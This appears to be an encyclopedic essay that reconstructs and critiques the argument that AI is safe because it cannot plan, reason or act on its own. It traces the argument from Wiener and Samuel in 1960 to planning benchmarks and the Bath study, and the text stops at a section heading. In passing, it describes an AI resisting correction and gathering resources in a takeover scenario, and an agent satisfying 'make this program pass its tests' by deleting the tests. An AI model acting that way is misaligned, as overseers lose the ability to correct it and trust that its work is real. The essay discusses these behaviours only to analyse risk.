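# Arguments that AI is not dangerous because it cannot plan, reason, understand or act on its own

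## What does it mean to dismiss AI risk because of a capability limit?

In debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a capability limit is a claim that AI systems lack some ability. Critics of the warnings have said that such systems cannot plan, cannot reason, do not understand the words they produce, or do nothing until a person starts them. Many of these critics conclude that a system without the ability cannot do serious harm, so the warnings are mistaken or at least premature. This argument is a dismissal from a limit. It was in print by 1960, and people still make it about the chatbots of the 2020s.

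Most current versions of this argument concern large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. By itself, an LLM only turns text into more text. Developers can also connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it work through a task over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Such a system is called an agent. The distinction matters when judging a claimed limit, because "it can only produce text" is a fair description of an LLM by itself but is misleading when the same model can run commands on a computer.

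In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found plenty of criticism of the idea of AI existential risk in interviews, opinion pieces and social media, but hardly any academic work that develops it systematically. They reconstructed three popular arguments, which they named the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They did not reconstruct the argument that AI is not dangerous because it lacks some capability, although they quote public figures who doubt predictions about what AI will be able to do. That argument needs reconstructing too, since people who use it tend to state only its first step.

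### The three premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Limit premise: AI systems lack ability X.
2. Persistence premise: they will go on lacking X for the period that matters.
3. Necessity premise: the harm in question cannot happen without X.

Conclusion: the harm in question will not happen during that period.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but not if any one is false. If AI systems already have X, there is no limit to argue from. If they lack X today but gain it in three years, the argument covers only those three years. If the harm can happen without X, the limit may be real and permanent and still give no protection. Showing that a premise is false removes one reason for thinking AI is safe, but it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, and there may be other reasons for thinking it safe.

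People are rarely certain of the premises, and their doubts compound. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the limit is real, 80% sure that it will last if it is real, and 80% sure that the harm requires the missing ability if both of those hold. Based on this argument alone, they can be about 58% confident in the conclusion (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576). The remaining 42% is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance of a disaster, because AI could still be safe for other reasons.

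### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The oldest clear example is an exchange in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Computers were by then moving into industry. American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years, according to Hong (2004) in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*.

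Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, entirely rejected the popular attitude that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put into it. People took this to mean that a machine must always stay open to human correction, and on that basis they "pooh-poohed" the dangers. Wiener thought machines had no such limit. Checkers programs at IBM went over the record of past games, changed the weight they gave to features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play could beat the person who had programmed them.

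But most of his article would hold even if the limit were real. A machine need not be cleverer than its operators to do damage, he argued, if it acts faster than they can follow. They may be able to switch it off but learn too late that they should. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he does not sense his body's position. In one example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. In another, a learning machine trained on war games controls the button in a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

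Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher behind the checkers work, replied that September. In the main part of his reply, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel held that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion.

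Samuel's argument contains all three premises. He claimed that a machine has no will and cannot originate anything. In his view it lacks these abilities because it is a machine, so better machines will lack them too. He also took it for granted that a machine would need purposes of its own to become dangerous in the way Wiener feared.

Samuel's own research is hard to reconcile with the premise that nothing comes out of a computer that was not put in. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he had reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. It started with the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features of the game, without their correct weights. In a plain sense, nobody put those weights in. Samuel could correctly answer that he had put in the procedure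 for finding them. But "put in" then covers everything that follows from the instructions, whether or not the programmer could have foreseen it, and in that sense the premise offers no assurance that the programmer will like the result.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article for *Fortune* magazine, reported Samuel's view that people must show a machine how to do each new thing, and that the greater understanding this requires will keep them on top. Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that the chance of building one was about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, although his own figures of 10 billion cells with 100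 connections each come to roughly $10 billion. Samuel thus considered such a machine unlikely rather than impossible, and that judgment depended on builders having to understand the brain's wiring before they could match what it does. Developers of LLMs have not needed that understanding, because training sets the connections in the network and can produce a working system without the developer knowing why it works.

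The necessity premise is the weakest of the three. The bottle factory can do harm even though nothing in it has a will. If everything in a machine comes from its programmer, that includes the programmer's mistakes, and a fast machine carries them out quickly. Samuel would probably have agreed and blamed the programmer. In comments he drafted two decades later on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". Part of the quarrel was over whom to hold responsible, which matters for law and morals but does not make the harm less likely.

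The same drafts show that Wiener himself once took the other side. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) recalled that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952, partly because he thought they would always be far less complex than the brain. Wiener had written that their dangers came from human stupidity in material form, not from "an independent will". Samuel faulted him for mistaking difficult tasks for impossible ones. Yet in one version of the comments, Samuel granted that the gap in complexity had narrowed and added that "the conclusion is still valid". By then he needed other grounds for his confidence. Two possible grounds were his conviction that machines have no will and a twenty-year record in which, as he saw it, Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. That record is evidence, but only about the machines of those twenty years.

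### Lovelace and Turing

The idea behind Samuel's slogan goes back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine and drew no conclusion about safety, so her remark supplies only a limit premise.

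Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, replied to Lovelace in 1950, ten years before Samuel wrote. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she knew, and that her remark did not rule out building one that learns. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, and he suggested that people who think this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also compared an idea given to a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile, where the disturbance dies away if the pile is below a critical size but keeps growing if it is above it. Turing thought that a machine that learned as a child does might cross such a threshold, though he did not claim he could prove it. He expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

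Another objection Turing collected, which he named "heads in the sand", is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Someone who argues this way starts with the wish for safety and arrives at the limit, instead of reasoning from the limit to safety. Turing thought this called for consolation more than refutation. The diagnosis is best used sparingly, because a comforting belief may still be true, and people can also talk themselves into believing in a machine's powers because the idea frightens or excites them.

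### How strong a limit, and against which harm

Hartree's point about Lovelace also applies to many other claims about what machines cannot do. These claims vary widely in strength, and people often switch between stronger and weaker ones. A test can settle whether "this year's systems cannot do X", and the next system may overturn the result. "LLMs cannot do X, however large they grow" is a claim about a method, as is the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that LLMs cannot really plan. Samuel's claim was broader still and covered every machine.

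The premise that a limit will last follows almost automatically if the limit applies to all machines, but it needs separate support if the limit applies only to this year's systems. A limit on a particular method lasts only as long as developers keep using that method, and people can disagree about what counts as the same method. For example, an LLM with a memory, a set of tools and further training on problem-solving may or may not count as the kind of system the limit was meant to describe. Broader limits are also harder to support with test results. Failed tests are good evidence about current systems but poor evidence about every possible machine, which requires an argument from principle. This year's test results are therefore not enough to conclude that AI will never be dangerous.

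The necessity premise means little unless the harm is specified. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do damage. An accident occurs when a system does damage that nobody wanted. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, though Swoboda and colleagues use the term only for extinction because most of the debate is about that. Extinction describes the scale of a harm, and misuse, an accident or loss of control could each lead to it in principle.

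Swoboda and colleagues divide the routes to extinction into two groups, one covering accidents and misuse and the other covering AI that pursues goals contrary to human interests. For misuse, they cite a case in which researchers repurposed a drug-design AI system, which generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Someone would still have to make and release one of these agents, but that person would supply the will, the plan and the understanding, so the software's lack of all three offers little reassurance.

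A capability limit is a stronger objection to the other route, a takeover by superintelligent machines. In Swoboda and colleagues' account, people find it hard to specify what they want; an AI with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources; it may improve its own intelligence repeatedly; it resists correction; and it eventually outwits every attempt to regain control. If AI systems could not plan over long periods or improve themselves, the later steps would fail, but the first would remain because it describes a limit on people. Even if a capability limit made a takeover very unlikely, it could do almost nothing to rule out a repeat of the bottle factory on a larger scale.

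### Arguments that resemble it

Other reasons not to worry about AI are often given alongside a capability limit, but they depend on different evidence. One is that AI will have no bad motives. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) offers arguments of this kind. AI systems might learn human values from examples about as well as image generators have learned human faces, which they almost never draw without a nose. Companies might also prefer systems that do a job reliably to systems that look for surprising new ways to do it. Both arguments are compatible with very capable AI, so proof that AI can plan would not refute them. Samuel's claim that machines lack a will could be about either capability or motives, since it can mean that a machine cannot form purposes or that it has only the purposes people gave it.

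The claim that people can always switch off a dangerous system is about people's powers and vigilance. It dismisses risk because of a capability limit only when its defenders add that no AI could foresee being switched off or find a way around it. The claim that AI will spread slowly, because firms, hospitals and armies take years to change how they work, is about how much time people will have to adapt. It could be true even of a system that can do everything.

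The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is even further from a capability argument, because it doesn't depend on what any AI system can or cannot do. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, such talk distracts from the harms AI does now because it brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows AI companies to frame the debate around the future, and draws legislators towards AI that does not yet exist. They find little support for these causal claims. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that the arrival of ChatGPT caused both the funding and the worry about extinction. Even if the argument were sound, its conclusion would be about where attention should go, and the risk could still be real.

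### Doubt without dismissal

Doubting what AI can do is a separate position from dismissing what it might do to people, and in the 1960 exchange Samuel and Wiener each held one without the other. Samuel expected a great deal of computers but saw no threat in them. According to Burck, he thought that within about twenty years businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees, and that machines would one day design more powerful machines, once people had shown them how. Wiener believed that the brain was far superior in the higher areas of logic and would stay better than the machine at some level for a long time, but that the danger was growing anyway. Among today's critics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that LLMs reason reliably and wants governments to regulate them, is closer to Wiener. People in that position accept the premise that AI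 is limited but reject the conclusion that it is not dangerous, usually because they think a system that is unreliable and widely used is itself a hazard.

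## Is AI safe because it cannot plan or reason?

Yann LeCun shares Marcus's doubts about LLMs but not his worries about the harm they might do. He is a New York University professor who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to pursue a different approach to AI. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence was "complete B.S." According to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*, he said that LLMs lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and a grasp of the physical world, all of which a cat has. Over the years he has made versions of this argument that differ in scope, so a result that refutes one may not refute another.

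### LeCun's claims and their scope

LeCun's idea of planning comes from control engineering. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from around the start of 2022, he described how engineers have computed rocket paths since the 1960s. A model predicts the rocket's next state from its current state and a possible action. The planner uses the model to simulate a sequence of actions, adjusts the sequence to bring the result closer to the goal, takes the first step and repeats the process. A teenager driving beside a cliff similarly knows that turning the wheel one way would send the car over the edge, so she doesn't have to try it. LeCun said a system without such a model would have to fall off thousands of times before it learned. Engineers mostly write the rocket's model by hand, but he wanted machines to learn models of everything else. He admitted he had no idea how they could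 learn to organise actions into plans at several levels of detail.

Yann LeCun considers text a poor source for a model of the world. In 2022 he argued that text alone could not teach a model what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. In March 2024 he estimated in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. The text an LLM is trained on would take 170,000 years to read but comes to only about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much. The estimate does not show that children need all this visual data. Each moment of vision mostly repeats the one before, and children born blind learn to plan without sight.

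LeCun's most famous comparison is with the house cat. In the 2022 interview he said that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a cat, and on 5 February 2023 he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached ours. A year later he added an argument, which Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in all. The largest LLMs had about as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. LeCun concluded that if a cat plans and reasons better than an LLM of the same size, LLMs must be missing something conceptually big. Language Log, a linguistics blog, objected that a connection in a brain is much more complicated than a parameter. If that complexity matters, the cat's brain is effectively larger than the LLM, which could partly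 explain why the cat plans and reasons better.

In May 2025 LeCun said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, as transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he granted that LLMs are very good at mathematics and code. But he said that for now AI spreads knowledge rather than creating it, and that people who would block a tool because they think it too dangerous are living in medieval obscurantism. He also said that an agent cannot be reliable unless it can anticipate the consequences of its actions, which is what he means by having a world model. He expects the real revolution to come from such agents and from AI that works in the physical world.

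The remarks about cats and new knowledge describe the systems of their day. The claims about text and scaling are broader and cover LLMs of any size, but none of these statements covers all machines. In the 2022 interview, LeCun gave "an unqualified yes" to the question of whether machines could match people in every domain, though he expected it to take a long time. Samuel, by contrast, thought that no computer could originate anything. LeCun's answer also means that his persistence premise holds only for a limited time, which he is working to shorten. If LLMs are harmless because they have no world model, that reassurance will not apply to a capable system that has one. For such systems, LeCun offers a different reason for confidence. In the Paris talk that Language Log quotes, he said that they should be "controllable and safe by design", which is a hope about engineering that no limit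 on their capabilities supports.

### How researchers test planning

Researchers who study automated planning use a narrower definition than LeCun's. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action is legal only under certain conditions and changes the state in a specified way. A plan is a series of legal actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. A program can check every step, so nobody has to judge a plan by how sensible it sounds.

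Blocksworld is the standard beginner's example of a planning problem. A robot hand can hold only one block at a time and may lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and the goal is to have the blue block on the red one. The shortest plan has four steps: lift the red block off the blue one, put it on the table, pick up the blue block, and stack it on the red one. With hundreds of blocks, a problem can take more than a thousand steps to solve.

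Blocksworld is also an old textbook problem, so a model may have seen many solutions in its training data. The "mystery" version makes recall harder by renaming everything while keeping the structure. In the version given in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), picking up a block is called "attack", putting it down is "succumb", and a block "craves" the one it sits on. A conventional planning program ignores the names, so it treats both versions as the same problem. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowing a particular puzzle.

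People would also find the mystery version harder, so a somewhat lower score does not prove that a model was only recalling. The model's mistakes are more informative than its score. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* tested an LLM that had learned to plan under the ordinary names and found that it tended to neglect the renamed rules and go back to producing ordinary Blocksworld moves, which looks much more like habit than planning.

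### PlanBench from GPT-4 to o1

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, the best-known planning test for LLMs, in 2022. The group has been the most careful defender of the view that LLMs cannot plan. Its paper *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reported a "catastrophic drop" in performance when names in the problems were changed. The paper concluded that whatever planning success LLMs had was probably pattern matching, because real reasoning should not depend on the names.

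The group kept testing new models on 600 small problems with three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that GPT-4 solved 210 of them under the ordinary names and one under the mystery names. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised the mystery score to only 26. When GPT-4 was given the translation from the mystery words back to the ordinary ones, it still solved only about 10%. The best ordinary LLM they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 376 problems under the ordinary names and five under the mystery names. On this evidence, the limit premise was well supported in mid-2024.

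In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary problems and 317 of the mystery ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, in case the mystery vocabulary had leaked into the training data, it still solved 224. Outside Blocksworld, in Logistics problems where trucks and planes deliver packages, it solved 94% under ordinary names and 52% after renaming, according to the group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

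But o1-preview did much worse on larger problems. It solved about 24% of 110 problems that had six to twenty blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved were among the shorter ones. It also did badly when no plan existed. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible but wrote a complete, useless plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner that runs on a personal computer, solved every problem in the original set in about a quarter of a second each.

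Whether o1 refuted the claim that LLMs cannot plan depends on what counts as an LLM. Kambhampati's group called o1 a "large reasoning model" and considered it a different kind of system, because OpenAI seemed to have trained it to search for useful chains of reasoning. The old claim is still true under that definition, and the group deserves credit for reporting o1's improvement in planning within about a week of its release. But the definition makes little difference to the argument that AI is safe because it cannot plan. The limits of ordinary LLMs in August 2024 were no reassurance about o1, which OpenAI released the next month.

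### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a much more famous study from Apple, examined this weakness on longer problems. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, two sets of *n* checkers swap places along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the player ferries actors and their agents over a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent while the actor's own agent is absent. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

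The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with and without the reasoning stage, making 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary versions matched or beat the reasoning versions on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on harder ones. Past a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below the length limit. Giving a model the procedure for solving a puzzle did not help. The team concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

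A reply soon followed, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. For larger groups, the Apple team used a boat that holds three people, and with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. A model's failure on those puzzles is therefore not evidence that it cannot reason.

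The reply also argued that the study had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. A Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each extra disk, and the Apple team allowed about 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If each move takes five tokens, a solution for thirteen disks fits and one for fourteen does not. So the limit explains failure on the largest towers but not on a tower of ten, which would need only about 5,000 tokens for the moves. The reply also pointed out that models could solve Hanoi when they could answer with a short program that generates the moves. This suggests that they had the method but failed to carry it out move by move.

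Small errors could produce much of the collapse without any sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never repairs a mistake would finish a seven-disk tower in 88% of attempts and a ten-disk tower in 36%, but a thirteen-disk tower in fewer than one attempt in 3,000. On a graph of accuracy against puzzle size, this would look like a sudden drop. Small errors would not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. The Apple team took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far extra thinking helps. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* interpreted it as a sign that the models have some awareness of their own length limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication on the Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles, describes a similar interpretation, in which models cut their effort on problems they cannot finish.

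The strongest finding in the Apple study is probably that giving the models an explicit procedure did not help. This finding is strong because following a known procedure requires only accuracy. It shows that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures in text, but not that they could not reason. It is also weak evidence about what an agent with a command line can do, since the agent could run a short program instead of writing out a thousand moves.

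### Newer models against conventional planners

Newer models can write very long plans even without tools. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with models from 2026) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight areas of the 2023 planning competition. These problems are far harder than PlanBench's original set, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models could not use tools, and a checking program rejected every invalid plan. For comparison, three conventional planners, including two winners of that competition, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu.

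| System | Test | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench, 600 small problems (Valmeekam and colleagues) | 210 (35%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| o1-preview | PlanBench, same problems | 587 (98%) | 317 (53%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 hard problems (Corrêa and colleagues) | 20 (6%) | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Same 360 problems | 205 (57%) | 152 (42%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same 360 problems | 245 (68%) | 231 (64%) |
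| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | Same 360 problems | 234 (65%) | 234 (65%) |

The right-hand column is most relevant to the claim that LLMs only match patterns. Renaming once eliminated nearly all of an LLM's success, but it now reduces Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 6%. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found that in four of the eight areas, Gemini often recognised the original puzzle from its structure, so memory may have helped it there. In the other four areas, where it never recognised the puzzle, its total fell only from 141 to 134. Even recognising a familiar puzzle in a page of random strings requires a model to work out what the rules do, which is much of what the renaming was meant to test.

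The lengths of the plans also bear on the Apple study. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729, more than the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. That plan was for Miconic, an elevator-control problem with repetitive actions, the kind of problem models do best on. Models can evidently carry out some long procedures without error, but it is less clear how often they can do so in less regular problems.

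The paper's title is right to use "rival" rather than "beat". Gemini led by 11 problems out of 360, and using the best of the three conventional planners for each area would have solved 253. Gemini was well ahead in Childsnack, a sandwich-making problem, but solved only 16 of 45 problems in Rovers, where one conventional planner solved 34. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. The test accepted any valid plan, and according to Corrêa and colleagues, conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

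These caveats concern cost, elegance and guarantees, and none of them shows that LLMs cannot plan. Conventional planners also need someone to write out each problem in a formal language first, whereas an LLM can start from ordinary words.

### What remains weak

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better. In the March 2024 interview, he asked why AI systems cannot learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old does, or learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go, as a 10-year-old can (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). His claim is about how fast systems learn, so a car that drives itself after millions of hours of practice would not refute it. Results on Blocksworld don't refute it either, because the model is given all the rules at the start and doesn't handle physical blocks.

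The best sign that the physical limit may also be overcome comes from LeCun's own programme. In June 2025 his colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, which first learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. According to the abstract, which Language Log reprints, it could plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, with no training data from those robots. Moving objects around a laboratory bench is much simpler than clearing a dinner table, but the result suggests that further research could close the gap.

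The models are also unreliable, because they often succeed but nobody can tell in advance when they will. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems. A conventional planner outputs only valid plans, while an LLM needs a separate program to catch its invalid ones. Corrêa and colleagues counted the valid plans that each system found, so their results do not show whether newer models still write plans for impossible goals, as o1 tended to. That tendency would matter if someone used an AI system to certify that a computer network has no route open to attackers, an example that Valmeekam and colleagues give.

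Long work on a computer combines these difficulties. An agent that spends days on a software project has to discover the rules as it goes and notice when an earlier step has failed. In a planning test, by contrast, the model gets complete rules and an exact definition of success, and nothing changes unless it acts. LeCun's demand for systems that foresee the consequences of their actions concerns work like the software project, and puzzle scores can't show whether agents meet it. The length of the real tasks that agents can finish is better evidence.

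### Which claims survive

The unqualified claim that LLMs cannot plan is false, because current systems can plan in the sense that planning researchers gave the word before the results came in. The unqualified claim that they cannot reason is also false. It is hard to reconcile with LeCun's own concession about mathematics and code, because writing a proof or debugging a program is reasoning on any ordinary understanding. He also calls the systems that do these things LLMs, so he cannot argue that reasoning models are a different kind of machine. Chatbots also pass his test of the pushed table, correctly answering that the object moves with the table. Many recent models have learned from images as well as text, so whether text alone is enough remains open to argument. In practice, though, a limit on learning from text alone offers no protection, since developers can use both.

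LeCun's claim that scaling alone will not reach human-level AI has not been refuted, in part because nobody is testing it. The models that learned to plan had extra training in reasoning, which Corrêa and colleagues consider the likely cause of GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1. LeCun can fairly say that this was more than scaling. But his claim is too narrow to support the premise that AI will stay limited, because it would show this only if developers did nothing except make their models larger.

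Other claims are too vague to test. Cats are better than LLMs at jumping and worse at algebra, and nobody has said how to combine these into one score. The term "new knowledge" is also vague. According to Xataka, companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, used it to find security vulnerabilities. A flaw that no one had noticed is new knowledge in the ordinary sense. If LeCun excluded such flaws because they were already implicit in the code, he would have to exclude most mathematics too. Turing made much the same point in his reply to Lovelace.

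The premise that AI's limitations will persist held up poorly in planning, the one area where researchers measured it closely. The first PlanBench tests came two years before o1, and little more than a year after o1, general-purpose models were competing with specialised planners on much harder problems. Robots may not improve as quickly, since physical skills may need data that nobody has yet collected. But the record in planning is a reason to distrust any timetable that assumes machines must acquire abilities in the order that animals did. LeCun told people to wait for an AI as clever as a cat before worrying about one cleverer than themselves, yet by his own account LLMs became very good at mathematics and code before any AI reached that level.

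## Is AI safe because it cannot learn or act on its own?

A month before OpenAI released o1, the University of Bath (2024) issued a press release headlined that AI poses no existential threat to humanity. The university argued that ChatGPT and other LLMs "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills", which leaves them "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". LeCun argues that LLMs are bad at working out what to do, whereas the university was addressing whether they would ever do something dangerous without being told to.

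### The Bath and Darmstadt study

The research behind the headline was *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024). Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath led it. It responded to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, so some people feared that the next model might have a hazardous skill its developers had not foreseen.

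In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) gave a model this prompt: "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". The model answered 12, because the examples show that the task is to add the two numbers and then add 1. The network itself does not change while the model answers, so the model keeps nothing it learned from the examples once they are gone from the prompt.

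The model in that example was a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Chatbots go through a further stage called instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on many tasks written as instructions with good answers. This stage makes emergent abilities hard to study. If a chatbot solves a logic puzzle without any examples in the prompt, the ability may have appeared because the model is large, or the tuning may have included similar puzzles. Tuning may also have taught the model to get from an instruction what a base model gets from examples.

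To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues compared base models without examples, base models with examples, and instruction-tuned models without examples. The first version of their paper, from September 2023, covered 22 tasks and 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters. In one type of puzzle, the model has to work out the order of five books on a shelf from clues such as "the blue book is to the left of the gray book". Over about 1,000 experiments, base models could not solve the tasks without examples. The tasks they could solve with examples overlapped heavily with those that instruction-tuned models solved without any. Lu and colleagues concluded that the tuned models were also using in-context learning, which an instruction could now trigger. They argued that in-context learning, memory and skill with language explained what LLMs could do, without supposing that reasoning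 had emerged.

In a follow-up study, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) did the instruction tuning themselves, so they knew exactly which tasks it included. They tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, none with more than 13 billion parameters, and tested them partly on tasks left out of the tuning. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks as base models that were given examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that the text a model first learns from limits which tasks it can solve, and that instruction tuning does not remove this limit.

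Both studies are good evidence that instruction tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. They are weaker evidence that those abilities fall short of reasoning, because two versions of the same network will tend to do well on the same tasks, whatever process each uses. The studies also provide little evidence about models that have had other kinds of training, such as o1 and its successors, which were trained with long practice in solving problems.

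### From the experiments to the headline

The press release went well beyond the experiments. It predicted that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" and said developers could keep deploying them "without safety concerns", though people might still misuse them. It also quoted Gurevych, who warned that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Her narrower claim was that no evidence supported the emergence of complex thinking skills associated with particular threats. Her own university, TU Darmstadt, was also more cautious. In the title of its announcement of the study, *LLMs* (2024), it described independent, complex thinking as "not (yet) possible". The word "yet" limits the claim to the models of the time, whereas Bath's "inherently" covers every LLM.

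It would be unfair to blame Bath's press office for the difference, because Tayyar Madabushi himself said in the release that the study had disposed of the fear that a model would "go away and do something completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". Getting from the experiments to that conclusion takes two further steps, and both are weak.

The argument first infers what LLMs will be able to do from how they solve tasks, but explaining an ability does not take it away. Bonial and colleagues summarise the study as finding that in-context learning grows more powerful as models get larger, until it reaches a critical point at which the model can solve a given task. This still fits Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability, because the larger model can solve the task and the smaller one cannot. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this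 research, points out that in-context learning need not improve in sudden jumps. If it improves smoothly, people might be able to forecast it. But forecasts have to be tested on later models, and the press release's forecast about complex reasoning did badly once developers gave models extra training in reasoning.

The second step in the argument is that a system that needs instructions can be controlled. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a blog post from February 2025, Tayyar Madabushi argued that following examples implies a lack of autonomy because anything beyond the most obvious task requires explicit and clear instructions. Even if that is true, an instruction usually names a goal and leaves most of the means open. "Make this program pass its tests" is a clear instruction, and an agent can carry it out by repairing the program or by deleting the tests.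 Wiener's bottle factory also followed its owner's instructions. The argument also assumes that the instructions come from a person, which is not always true now that agents can send messages to one another.

### Narrower and older versions

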